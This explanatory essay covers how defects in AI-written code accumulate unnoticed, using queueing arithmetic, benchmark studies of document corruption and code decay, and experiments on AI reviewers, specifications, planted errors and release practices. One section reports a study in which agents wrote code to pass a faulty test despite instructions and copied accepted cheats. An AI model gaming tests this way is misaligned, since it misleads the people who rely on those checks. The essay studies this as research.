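Developers who distrust AI tools don't always check their output. In Stack Overflow's 2025 Developer Survey, 46% of respondents said they distrusted the accuracy of AI tools, and 33% said they trusted it. In a survey that the software company Sonar published in January 2026, 96% of developers said they didn't fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48% said they always checked it before committing it. Sonar sells tools for checking code, so it has a commercial interest in showing that developers check too little. "Fully" and "always" are also strict standards, and a developer who checks nine changes out of ten wouldn't be counted in the 48%.

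Records of real reviews are a better guide to behaviour than surveys, but the rise in approvals that Yu, Jia and colleagues found could reflect growing trust, better code or both.

A developer can distrust AI-generated code in general and still accept a particular change because it looks right and passes its tests. Neither survey figure shows whether developers had learned of errors late, so they don't establish how much late discovery contributed to that distrust.

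## How do hidden defects accumulate?

The hypothetical team merges 50 defective changes a month, and each stays hidden for six months on average. Every month, people discover some old defects while the team accepts new ones. The number of hidden defects depends on how fast the team merges them and how long they stay hidden.

### Little's law

In the long run, if neither figure changes,

number hidden = defects accepted per month × average months hidden

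For the team, this gives 50 × 6 = 300. John Little proved the relation for queues in 1961. In a shop, for example, the average number of customers equals the average rate at which they arrive multiplied by the average time they stay.

Counting over a long period shows why it holds. In ten years the team accepts 6,000 defects. At six months each, they spend 36,000 months hidden in total. Ten years contain 120 months, so on average 36,000 / 120 = 300 defects are hidden at once. (Defects already hidden at the start, or still hidden at the end, change this only slightly.)

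For a given average delay, the total number of hidden defects is the same however the individual delays vary, but the mix of defects changes. In the earlier variant, half of the defects take one month to discover on average and the other half take eleven. There are still 300 hidden defects, but 25 × 11 = 275 of them are the kind that takes eleven months. The team would discover equal numbers of both kinds each month, so its discoveries would give a poor picture of what remains in the code.

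| What changes | Defects accepted per month | Average months hidden | Hidden in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 6 | 300 |
| Output doubles | 100 | 6 | 600 |
| Defect rate halves | 25 | 6 | 150 |
| Latency halves | 50 | 3 | 150 |
| Output doubles and defect rate halves | 50 | 6 | 300 |

A more reliable AI system therefore doesn't reduce the number of hidden defects if the team uses it to produce proportionally more work. Halving the defect rate and halving the time to discovery reduce the number of hidden defects equally, but they affect monthly discoveries differently. If the defect rate halves, monthly discoveries eventually fall from 50 to 25. If the time to discovery halves, they eventually return to 50, but the team first discovers an extra 150 old defects, which temporarily makes the work look worse even though detection has improved.

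### While output is still growing

Little's law can mislead a team that has recently started using AI or is rapidly increasing its use. With the exponential delays assumed earlier, a team that starts with no hidden defects has 118 after three months, 190 after six and 259 after a year.

Now suppose the team's output has doubled every six months for years and has just reached 1,000 changes a month. Only about 177 defects are hidden, because the team accepted far fewer defects in earlier months. Multiplying the current 50 defects a month by six months gives 300, which overstates the current total but is still a useful warning, because the total would climb to 300 even if output stopped growing now.

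In practice, the team knows only about the defects it has discovered, and relying on these makes it underestimate how many remain hidden. It discovers about 30 a month, and they were hidden for only 3.5 months on average because most of the code is new. Multiplying these figures gives an estimate of 105 hidden defects, while the true number is 177.

### Addition and compounding

The defects described so far are independent, so they only add up. An error in a login page, for instance, doesn't affect one in a billing function. Errors compound when later work builds on them. An agent that writes a refund feature may copy the mistaken division by 365 from the fee function, and a colleague may then base a revenue forecast on both the fees and the refunds.

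Let R be the average number of further defects that each defect directly causes before somebody recognises it. If those also stay hidden for six months on average, the team has

number hidden = 300 / (1 − R)

With R = 0.5, it has 600 hidden defects instead of 300. As R approaches 1, the number grows without limit.

Compounding makes early discovery more valuable. If a defect causes further defects at a steady pace for as long as it stays hidden, halving the latency also halves R. The number of hidden defects then drops from 600 to 200, whereas halving the original defect rate only lowers it to 300. Nobody seems to have measured R for AI-generated work in use, but several experiments show how errors build up when AI systems repeatedly edit the same material.

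### Twenty edits to a document

In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested 19 models on real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. Checking a long series of edits normally requires an expert to write out the correct result of each one. The researchers avoided this by giving the models pairs of instructions in which the second should undo the first.

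In one pair of steps, the model splits an organisation's accounts into a separate file for each expense category, then merges them back into one file in date order. If it does both steps correctly, the result matches the original, so the original serves as the answer key. Ten such pairs make 20 interactions. Each interaction is a new session, so the model receives the current documents but not the earlier conversation.

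A program for each field compares the result's content with the original's. For a recipe, changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg doesn't affect the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers it. After 20 interactions, the average loss was about 25% of the score for the three best models and about 50% across all 19. Python code was the main exception, and 17 of the 19 models preserved it almost perfectly. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, scored at least 98% in only 11 of the 52 fields.

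"Lost" includes content that is still there but wrong. For the two Claude models, only about a quarter of the damage was missing items, and the rest was altered or invented content. A wrong amount in an account book can be harder to notice than a missing entry because it doesn't make the book shorter.

The method can't show which of the two steps went wrong, and a model that ignored both instructions would get a perfect score. Laban and colleagues therefore had another model check 12,409 steps, and it judged that the tested models had at least partly attempted 93.8% of them. About one step in six was only partly attempted, which may make the scores too high. Nobody read the documents between edits, so the experiment measures how damage builds up without review, not how long a reader would take to notice it.

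### Does the damage compound?

Laban and colleagues describe the errors as compounding over long interactions. In their results, Claude 4.6 Opus scored 94.2% after the first pair of edits and 73.1% after ten pairs, so the later pairs destroyed less on average than the first. If every later pair had destroyed the same proportion of what was left, the final score would have been 55% (0.942 to the tenth power). If every pair had destroyed the same 5.8 points as the first, it would have been 42%.

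| Model | After 2 interactions | After 20, same proportion lost each time | After 20, same amount lost each time | After 20, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 72% | 68% | 80.9% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 55% | 42% | 73.1% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 56% | 43% | 71.5% |

All 19 models lost less than they would have at a constant proportional rate. Damage kept accumulating, but more slowly over time. In a longer run, GPT 5.4 fell from about 73% after 20 interactions to 59% after 100.

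The damage probably slowed partly because edits were repeated. Each set of documents had only five to ten pairs of edits, so most runs had to reuse some. When GPT 5.4 repeated a single pair ten times, its score fell only to 87.1%, but it fell to 66.9% when the model rotated through different pairs on the same documents. New kinds of edit seem to cause most of the damage, so the slowdown might be smaller for an employee whose requests keep changing.

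Some documents are also more fragile than others. Most of the damage came from single pairs of edits that each lowered the score by at least 10 points. The first pair caused such a drop in 13.7% of Claude 4.6 Opus's runs. If every pair had carried the same risk, 77% of runs would have had one by the end, but only 49.7% did. Fragile combinations of document and edit tend to fail early, and the average then falls more slowly because the remaining combinations are sturdier.

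The average scores are no evidence that damage accelerates, but the slowdown doesn't rule out compounding in individual runs. About 8% of the steps in the worst-scoring pairs were no longer possible because earlier errors had destroyed the material the edit needed.

### Newer models and better tools

Scores on this test rose from 14.7% for GPT-4o to 71.5% for GPT 5.4, released 16 months later. Nobody seems to have published scores for the models of late 2026, which would probably do better.

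*AVCodeEdit* (2026) tested more recent models on a different task. Three models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, edited videos by writing code, with one new request in each of three rounds. Of the checks for preserving the original material that a model initially passed, between 88% and 92% still passed by the third round. The models' own completed edits survived slightly more often, at over 92%. Newer agents can thus still damage things nobody asked them to change, although three rounds are too few to show whether the damage speeds up or slows down.

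In the experiment by Laban and colleagues, four models scored about 6 points lower on average when they had tools to run code and open and save files. GPT 5.4's score fell from 71.5% to 68.3%. The researchers had built only a basic set of tools. In May 2026, Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* described the experiment as a deliberate stress test and argued that commercial systems can reduce the damage by checking their own work. That is plausible, but the note gives no figures to support it, and Microsoft sells such systems.

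### Building on earlier code

An agent that extends its own program has to build on its earlier decisions. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 36 programming projects, each divided into three to eight stages. One project starts as a search tool for Python files and later has to handle other programming languages. At each stage, the agent received its existing code and a new specification, but not the earlier conversation or the tests.

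The best model, GPT 5.5, got everything new right at 55 of the 196 stages, but at 26 of those 55 the program failed tests from earlier stages. Some of these failures were old mistakes the agent had carried along, and others may have been old features it had just broken. The published totals don't separate the two.

Across the models, the share of stages at which the main new features worked fell from 64.6% to 35.5% over the course of a project. Compounding defects could explain this decline, but later stages may also be harder. The agents' code also became harder to extend. In 77% of the runs, a growing share of the program's complexity was in functions that were already complicated. This doesn't necessarily cause a wrong result, but it can make the next error more likely.

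Errors can also spread through the conversation history. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that models make more mistakes when the history contains their own earlier mistakes, and that giving a small model only the most recent turns improved its results. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), the effect disappears when models reason before answering, so it may matter less for current systems. It can't explain the damaged documents, because Laban and colleagues started a new session for every edit.

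### More agent code, more fixes

If agents' code brings more defects into a project, developers should spend more of their time on repairs as that code accumulates. Xia and Miller tested this in their 182 open-source projects by comparing the share of a project's code that agents had written by the end of each month with the share of the next month's commits that were corrective, such as bug fixes.

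Each additional 10 percentage points of agent-written code was associated with about 8% higher odds that a commit was corrective (interval 5% to 12%). If 20% of a typical project's commits are corrective, the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Raising them by 8% gives 0.27, which corresponds to 21.3% of commits, or a little over one more corrective commit per hundred.

Agent code may not be the cause of this association. Xia and Miller controlled for each project's usual rate of corrective work and its number of commits, but much else changed during the year in which the share of agent code rose. A team rushing towards a release might use agents more and also make more mistakes. A team with many known bugs might adopt agents to fix them.

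The odds that a commit made by a person was corrective also rose, by about 8.6%, so fixes by agents can't fully explain the increase. But if agents take over the work on new features, fixes will make up more of people's remaining work, even if the number of bugs stays the same.

It is also hard to estimate the number of hidden defects from the number of fixes, because fixes mostly count defects that people have already found. Fixes can rise because more defects are arriving or because people are finding old ones sooner. In the second case, the number still hidden is falling.

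### When agents copy accepted work

Accepted work also serves as an example for later work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) examines how this can spread bad solutions among AI agents. In 17 experiments, agents worked on programming problems in which one test was faulty, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions told the agents not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to report the problem if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it wrote such code to pass the faulty test.

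In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Agents were much more likely to copy the same code when the record marked it as accepted than when it marked it as rejected or left it unmarked.

When the record also showed that an audit had later reversed the acceptance, the share of agents that copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. Warnings from an honest teammate worked much better before acceptance. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if the record already marked it as accepted. A correction made after acceptance may therefore leave much of the example's influence in place.

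Cheating did not always spread. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, although Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model often copied cheats. In networks of 256 agents, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the next problem. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every experiment used the same kind of task.

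Cheating also differs from honest error in ways that affect how it spreads. The agents had read the rule they broke, whereas an agent that divides by 365 in a leap year breaks no instruction it has noticed. The cheat also helped the agents that copied it, because it passed a test that correct code failed. Dividing by 365 has no such advantage, since correct code would pass the same tests. An agent might still copy the error because it appears in accepted code and looks like the project's normal practice. Vaid's results make that more plausible, but the experiments did not test it.

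### What keeps the number down

Projects replace code, so some defects disappear before anyone notices them. Replacement matters most for defects that nobody would ever discover. Suppose 5 of the hypothetical team's 50 monthly defects are of this kind. If the code stayed forever, their number would grow by 60 a year without limit. If the team replaces 2% of its code every month, each of these defects lasts 50 months on average, and their number levels off at 250. The other 45 defects a month add about 240 to that total. Replacement affects them less, shortening their average time in the code only from 6 months to 5.4.

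In the projects Xia and Miller studied, later commits changed about a quarter of the lines written by agents during the study, mostly for reasons other than fixing bugs. Not all of these changes would have removed an error, and a complete rewrite can introduce new ones.

Agents also repair code that agents wrote. Xia and Miller found that agents made nearly half of all changes to agent-written lines, and close to half of the bug fixes. These repairs can remove defects without taking much of people's time, but each repair may itself be wrong. If the hypothetical team's agents fix 50 defects a month and 5% of the fixes are defective, they add two or three new defects a month.

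A better model may also recognise errors in code that the team accepted from an older one. None of the studies above measures how many hidden defects this removes, but we can use Little's law to estimate how long the benefit of one search would last. Suppose a new model searches the team's code once and finds 100 of the 300 hidden defects, slow and fast kinds alike. If the team still accepts 50 a month and otherwise discovers them as slowly as before, the number of hidden defects rises from 200 to about 263 in six months. To keep it at 200, the team would have to find about 17 more defects a month than it otherwise would.

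## What finds these errors sooner, or limits the harm?

A team can reduce its hidden defects by accepting fewer errors or by recognising them sooner. It can also organise its work so that an error does less damage before anyone finds it. AI review is the most popular remedy and has the most direct evidence.

### One AI reviewer

Shen and colleagues checked whether an AI reviewer stops wrong patches that pass the tests. They used their 90 Django patches, 55 of which were wrong by the corrected labels. Three Claude 5.5 models (Opus, the cheaper Sonnet and the much cheaper Haiku) each reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work a model does before it answers. The reviewers could read the issue and the project's code, run commands and write their own tests, but they couldn't see the official fix or the stronger tests.

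| Model | Wrong patches accepted at low effort | At medium | At high | Correct patches rejected at high | Cost per review at high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | 67% | 47% | 45% | 6% | $0.12 |
| Sonnet | 65% | 60% | 49% | 9% | $0.05 |
| Haiku | 78% | 64% | 51% | 11% | $0.01 |

Every setting let through at least 45% of the wrong patches. Shen and colleagues count 16.7% of the Django patches that pass the original tests as wrong. Of 1,000 such patches, 167 would be wrong, and Opus at high effort would accept 76 of them along with 785 of the 833 correct ones. About 9% of the accepted patches would then be wrong, compared with 16.7% without a reviewer. The share would also be about 9% if the reviewer rejected 9% of the correct patches, the average over all nine settings. Price is hardly an obstacle, since the 1,000 reviews would cost about $120.

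The main dispute is whether 32 of the wrong patches fail only because the stronger tests require more than the issue does. Opus at high effort accepted 17 of those 32, but only 8 of the other 23 (35%). If 7% of incoming patches are wrong (the lower estimate for this benchmark) and the reviewer misses 35% of them, about 3% of the accepted patches are wrong. Opus 5.5, one of the models under test, made the judgement about the 32, and no person has checked it. It found six patches for which the issue clearly required the tested behaviour. Opus accepted one of them, but six patches are too few to give a miss rate.

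Many of the misses were failures of judgement. In 111 of the 290 reviews that approved a wrong patch, the reviewer described the defect that made it wrong but passed the patch anyway. A team that looks only at the verdict misses these warnings. Reading the comments on approved changes might catch some of them, but the team would also spend time on concerns that turn out to be unfounded.

The results may not carry over to private code. When Opus saw only the issue text, it reproduced 67% of the official fixes' lines that the issue didn't contain, so it had probably seen many of these fixes in training. Remembering a fix didn't seem to help it reject wrong patches. At high effort, it accepted 57% of the wrong patches when it recalled the official fix completely and 31% when it recalled the fix in part. Perhaps it compared the patch with the fix it remembered and overlooked the difference, or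 those patches were harder to judge. The model wouldn't remember fixes to a company's own code, but it would also know the project less well.

### Several reviewers

Two reviewers catch more errors together than either does alone if they miss different ones. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 of the 100 errors, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93.

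The seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statement on whether the researchers had registered their plans in advance, along with their assurance that they had reported every measure. Without these, a careful reader would ask whether the researchers had run many analyses and published only the ones that worked, but no system asked. Human reviewers also have difficulty noticing missing code.

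Pooling reviews creates a lot of reading. The 11 systems whose results Litvak lists made 3,641 comments, or about 364 per paper, though many are presumably duplicates. Litvak didn't check how many comments were valid, so the experiment gives miss rates but no false-alarm rates. An AI judge matched the comments to the planted errors, and Litvak checked only some of the matches. The planted errors may also differ from the ones researchers make. Litvak's first set was so easy that the models found nearly all of the errors, and the harder set contains more deletions.

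A second review by the same model adds less. Litvak ran the general-purpose models three times on each paper, and the repeats caught no further errors. When Shen and colleagues repeated 20 of the Opus reviews, every verdict stayed the same.

A second review may catch more errors if a different model does it. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, used 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6, including code and tutorials, with 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the same Claude model, each in a new session, caught 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 caught 56.7%. But the mixed pair didn't catch significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from adding a better reviewer rather than a different one.

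Different models also miss some of the same errors. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), five models reviewed 150 samples of code, and in 19 of them no model found anything. In the Django experiment, Opus at medium effort missed 26 of the 55 wrong patches and Haiku at high effort missed 28. They missed 21 of the same patches, compared with about 13 if their misses had been independent. Adding Haiku's review to Opus's therefore lowers the miss rate only from 47% to 38%.

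Human reviewers seem to vary more than AI reviewers in what they notice. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists rate 2,960 individual criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. Two AI reviewers' criticisms overlapped by 21%, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. About a quarter of the AI criticisms were ones that no human reviewer had raised. This is a reason to add an AI reviewer to a human one rather than replace the human with a panel of AI reviewers, at least for scientific papers.

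### Estimating what the reviewers missed

The overlap between the errors that different reviewers find can also help estimate how many errors remain. The method, capture-recapture, comes from biology. To count the fish in a lake, a biologist catches some, marks them and puts them back. If half of the marked fish turn up in a second catch, that catch probably contains about half of all the fish in the lake.

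Suppose two people independently check a document. Anna finds 20 errors and Ben finds 15, and 10 of these are the same. Ben found 10 of Anna's 20, or half. If he found half of all the errors, and he found 15, there must be 30:

estimated total = errors found by the first × errors found by the second / errors found by both = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Together they found 25 different errors, so the estimate is that 5 remain.

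The calculation assumes that Ben is as likely to find an error that Anna missed as one that she found. Usually he is less likely to, because the errors Anna found tend to be the easy ones. Suppose the document also contains 20 errors that only an accountant would recognise, and neither Anna nor Ben is an accountant. There are then 50 errors, but their lists are the same, so the estimate is still 30. They would expect 5 remaining errors when there are 25.

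The Django experiment has the same problem. Opus at medium effort rejected 29 wrong patches, Haiku at high effort rejected 27, and both rejected 22 of the same ones. The formula estimates the total number of wrong patches as 29 × 27 / 22, or about 36. The two models had rejected 34 between them, so a team would conclude that they had missed about two. According to the study's labels, there were 55 wrong patches, so the models had missed 21.

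False findings instead make the estimate too high. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes a parallel in ecology, where mistakes in reading an animal's DNA create "ghost" animals that nobody catches again, which makes the population look too large. If Anna and Ben each also reported five false findings, none of them matching, the formula would give 25 × 20 / 10 = 50. Somebody therefore has to verify the findings before counting them, which matters for AI reviewers that make dozens of comments.

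*Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) tested several versions of the method on documents with known defects, reviewed by software professionals at NASA. With fewer than four reviewers, no version was accurate enough, and estimates of the number of defects could be far too low. The paper recommends using at least four reviewers and a version that allows some defects to be harder to find than others.

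A rough estimate may still be good enough to decide whether to check a document again. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) simulated reviews by two people and found that a version of the estimate adjusted for small numbers led to better decisions than never checking again. For Anna and Ben, the adjusted version gives 29.5 instead of 30. In practice, a high estimate based on verified findings is a good reason to check again, but a low one is only weak reassurance.

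### Written specifications

A reviewer who doesn't know what the code is supposed to do can only judge whether it looks reasonable. An executable specification states the requirement as concrete examples that a program can run as tests. For the invented fee function, one example could be that a customer who stays for all of 2028 at a yearly fee of 3,660 is charged 3,660.00. The function would fail that test on the day the agent wrote it, two years before a customer could notice the error.

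Zietsman (2026) compared such specifications with AI review in three small experiments. Each used five short Python functions with one planted bug per function. An AI model reviewed each function five times without a specification, and a program separately tested each function against prepared examples of the correct behaviour.

The first experiment used five textbook mistakes, such as a loop that stops one step too early, and Claude found all of them in every run. The second used five bugs that broke the conventions of particular fields. Claude always found three of these, including an insurance premium divided by a fixed 365 days, which is the same error as in the fee function. It found a mistake about company shares in four runs out of five. It never found the fifth, a method of estimating interest rates between two known points that is reasonable in general but not standard in bond markets.

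The result for 365 suggests that an AI reviewer might well catch the error in the fee function. But the reviewer would be looking at one short function, which is easier than spotting the same line within a large change.

The third experiment used four AI tools and more obscure conventions.

| Planted bug | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel reserves for jet and piston aircraft swapped | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
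| Wrong boundary for the "gas day" in the energy trade | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| A medical code listed as the main diagnosis, which the coding rules forbid | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Wrong check on a ship's identification number | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Wrong electricity charge | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Claude missed the fuel bug in all five runs, each time stating the swapped values as the official rule and declaring the code correct. Amazon Q found the gas-day bug in every run at first, but in only two runs after Zietsman removed an unused line of code that hinted at it.

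The prepared examples caught all 15 bugs, but that was almost guaranteed, because they targeted bugs whose location was already known. A real specification is written before anyone knows what will go wrong. The percentages are also rough, because each experiment used only five functions. The experiments support the narrower point that an AI reviewer's success depends on whether the convention can be learned from the code or the model's training. Violations of a rule that exists only in a company's internal policy would presumably be the hardest to catch.

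An accident in the second experiment supports the same point. In the first version, each function's description stated the convention, so the reviewer could simply compare the code with the description. Zietsman removed those statements and reran the experiment.

Giving a reviewer the requirements in plain prose doesn't always help. In Song's experiment, two of the three outside models scored two or three points higher without the original request, and the third scored about the same. Song didn't test whether chance could explain those differences. An executable test has the advantage that no reviewer has to interpret it.

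Writing a specification takes time from somebody who knows the field. A hospital's coding expert could write down the diagnosis rule in a minute, but a programmer wouldn't know to ask for it. Specifications also leave out whatever the people writing them didn't think of, so they work best as general rules that cover cases nobody has listed, such as "every full year costs the yearly fee".

### Planting errors to test reviewers

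Reviewers who rarely learn what they missed could practice on planted errors. Airports have done this for years with a system called threat image projection, which adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. If the security officer presses the alarm button, the system immediately shows whether the object was planted.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 officers at a European airport over four years. They compared the officers' scores on these images with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Officers who scored one standard deviation higher on the planted images had almost 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test.

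Scores on planted images are better for ranking officers than for estimating what share of smuggled items each one detects. Officers detected a larger share of the planted images than of the smuggled items, probably because some planted images look artificial. The same problem occurs in software, where Briand and colleagues report an older view that planted defects are much easier to find than natural ones. If that holds for AI-written code, a reviewer who catches 80% of the planted errors will catch less than 80% of the real ones.

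Planted items may also improve detection directly, by making errors seem less rare. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for a letter present in only 10% of the images. Adding 50 planted targets to 250 ordinary images raised the share of ordinary targets the students found.

The benefit was mostly limited to targets that resembled the planted ones. In a later experiment, participants searched for two letters, one of which made up 80% of the planted targets. Detection of that letter in the ordinary images rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Detection of the other letter rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be due to chance. Planting missing definitions would therefore probably do little to help a reviewer spot a wrong interest-rate convention.

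Participants got better at finding the common target even without feedback on which targets were planted. Those who received feedback detected more targets overall, but their lead was not significantly larger with planted targets than without them, so the two groups may have differed for other reasons.

Scoring individuals takes a lot of data. Buser and colleagues found that an officer had to see about 100 planted images in six months before the scores separated good officers from weaker ones reasonably well, and several hundred before an airport could use the scores to make decisions about individuals. Planted images appeared in 2.9% of bags. At that rate, a code reviewer who reads 50 changes a month would see one or two planted errors a month and take almost six years to reach 100.

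A whole team can get a useful figure much sooner. If the hypothetical team plants errors in 2.9% of its 1,000 monthly changes, it has 174 results after six months, enough to estimate its overall miss rate to within about 7 percentage points. It gets each result on the day of the review, whereas an ordinary defect takes six months to be found. The system must prevent planted errors that reviewers miss from being merged. Code review involves more reasoning and less scanning than baggage screening or letter searches, so the size of the benefit for code is a guess.

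### Checking accepted work again

A team can review a random sample of accepted changes again instead of waiting for complaints. El Emam and Laitenberger cite a literature review in which inspections found, on average, 57% of the defects in code and design documents. They also cite a Hewlett-Packard survey in which over half of the respondents had never inspected anything a second time. Those inspections took place during development, but a second review can also find missed defects in work already in use.

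Random re-inspection removes few defects for the time it takes. If the hypothetical team re-reads 100 of last month's 1,000 changes, about five will contain an error. A reader who catches half of those will find two or three of the 50 defects the team accepted that month. Re-reading the 100 changes takes 18 hours at 10.8 minutes each, the time successful participants needed in the programming experiment.

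The second reading is more useful as a measurement. One month after the merge, the error rate estimated from complaints alone is 0.8%. If the second reading finds errors in 2.5% of the sample, and the readers miss half of the planted errors, the estimate is 2.5% / 0.5 = 5%, which is correct. A single month's sample is too small to rely on, because the readers could easily find no errors or five, giving estimates of 0% or 10%. After a year of monthly samples, the estimate would be much steadier.

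Re-reading also allows a fairer comparison between an old and a new AI model. The older model's work is at a disadvantage because people have had more time to find its errors. If the team re-reads a sample of changes from each model in the same week, that disadvantage disappears, unless the new model's errors are harder to see. A different person or AI model should do the re-reading, because the original reviewer would tend to miss the same things again.

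### Releasing changes gradually

Many companies first release a change to a small share of users, watch for trouble, and then extend it in steps. If something goes wrong, they switch back to the old version, which is called a rollback. If a fault immediately affects everyone who receives the change, starting with 1% of users limits the harm to that 1%.

A gradual release limits harm only while it is under way. In the hypothetical team, people discover about 8% of defects within two weeks of the merge, so a two-week gradual release would reveal at most about four of the 50, and probably fewer because fewer people would be using the new version. The fee function would pass every stage, because all the stages would end before 2028.

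Microsoft's outage of November 2026 is an example of this limit. The faulty Windows fix had run without trouble for over three months, and by the time it caused the outage, the company could no longer undo it quickly. Keeping the old behaviour available behind a switch for longer would make a late rollback possible, but programmers would have to maintain and test both versions.

Wu's developers took a similar approach with a tool that corrects differences between the AI assistant's intended and actual schedule. At first the tool only reported differences. It then showed what it would change, and it began making changes only after a week without any discrepancy. A bug in the tool still later added the same duplicate entry to the schedule three times, until the developers stopped the daily audit from making changes.

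Neither case shows how much harm gradual release prevents on average. The argument for gradual release rests on long engineering practice and simple arithmetic, and is strongest for failures that happen quickly and visibly.

### Breaking things to test the alarms

A silent alarm can mean that nothing is wrong or that the alarm doesn't work. A team can test the alarm by deliberately causing the problem it should detect, seeing whether it goes off, and then undoing the damage. This is how Wu's developers found the 67 checks that had run an empty piece of code for months.

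They found other useless checks in the same way. Some searched the code for a phrase and found it in their own text, so they could never fail. Some tests used sample data that contained the same wrong assumption as the code. Researchers use mutants on the same principle to strengthen a benchmark's tests.

The developers also tried 16 ways of damaging the system, ten of them copied from earlier incidents. The checks missed some at first but caught all 16 after the developers added more checks. This is good evidence that the checks would now detect the same damage, but little evidence that they would detect failures nobody has imagined.

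An outage in Wu's system shows what such a test might have found. The program that connects the assistant to its messaging channels was down for nine hours while three safeguards failed. A filter that mutes messages at night also blocked the emergency alarm. A monitoring program wrote a warning to a log but alerted nobody. A restart script reported success without checking whether the restart had worked. If the developers had deliberately switched the program off one night, they would probably have found all three problems by morning. Wu concluded that an alarm shouldn't depend on the system it monitors.

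Alarms can't catch errors that nobody has defined, so Wu's operator also reads the assistant's output every week. The developers later had an AI model similarly criticise the previous day's output. It found real problems, including an invented claim and two bugs in its own program, but it once reported that text was cut off when it was complete. An AI reviewer can also fail silently, so it needs the same tests.

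Deliberately damaging a system is risky, so teams usually start with a copy of it or choose a quiet hour. Wu's evidence comes from a single small system, but the main finding needs little statistical support, because a single test in which a check passes while its rule is broken shows that the check is not working.

### Recording which model produced what

When someone discovers an error months after the merge, the team needs to know where else it might be. A record of which AI model wrote each change, what instructions it had, and who or what reviewed the change lets the team search for similar work. If a customer reports the fee error in 2028, for example, the team could list every change that the same agent made under the same instructions and look for other date calculations.

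Records also let the team compare two models at the same age and avoid attributing an earlier model's errors to the current one. Liu and colleagues could not compare AI code with human code because they lacked such records.

Song's study shows how missing records can weaken a result. While checking the data, Song found that in one set of 30 reviews, 92% of the error descriptions appeared word for word in the script that had saved them. The descriptions might have been the model's real output or text from somewhere else. Song couldn't tell which because no original output remained, and so left out the whole set. The files under review also didn't record which model had written them, so Song had to rely on separate logs.

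A model's name may not be enough to identify the version used. Litvak notes that some names refer to whichever version the provider currently offers, and that the commercial review tools didn't reveal a version at all. The record therefore also needs the date of the work. Software can easily save all this automatically when the change is made, but it may be impossible to reconstruct two years later.

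Records shorten the search for related errors once the first is found, but they never reveal that first error. Their value therefore depends on how often one error is accompanied by related ones. The argument for keeping records rests on practice and on these examples, not on a measured reduction in harm.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Errors it catches best | Delay it removes | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
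| AI reviewer | Familiar mistakes visible in the code | All of it, for errors it stops before acceptance | Experiments on code |
| Several different reviewers | Errors that only some reviewers can see | All of it, for errors they stop before acceptance | Experiments on papers and code |
| Written specification | Violations of rules that somebody wrote down | All of it, for the rules it covers | Three very small experiments |
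| Planted errors | Errors that resemble the planted ones | The wait to learn the reviewers' miss rate | Airport data and laboratory searches |
| Random re-inspection | Errors a fresh reader can see | The wait for complaints, in the sample | Arithmetic and practice |
| Gradual release | Quick, visible failures | Little, but it limits the harm | Practice and individual cases |
| Deliberate damage | Alarms and checks that don't work | The time a known kind of failure stays silent | One detailed case |
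| Records of origin | Relatives of an error already found | The search after the first discovery | Practice and individual cases |

A remedy reduces the number of hidden defects more when it removes errors that take a long time to discover than when it removes the same number of errors that are found quickly. In one version of the hypothetical team, 25 of the 50 monthly defects take a month to discover and 25 take eleven months, so 300 are hidden at any time. An AI reviewer that stops half of each kind would lower that to 150. If it instead stopped all of the one-month defects and none of the eleven-month ones, it would also halve the number of defects the team accepts, but 275 would still be hidden.

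None of the AI-review experiments recorded how long the missed errors would have stayed hidden in use, so they can't show which case is closer to reality. Zietsman's results hint at the less favourable one, since Claude found the textbook mistakes every time but missed some of the conventions that only a specialist would notice. A team in that position would gain more by finding the slow errors sooner. If it found them after five months instead of eleven, 150 defects would be hidden, even if its reviewers caught no more errors than before.
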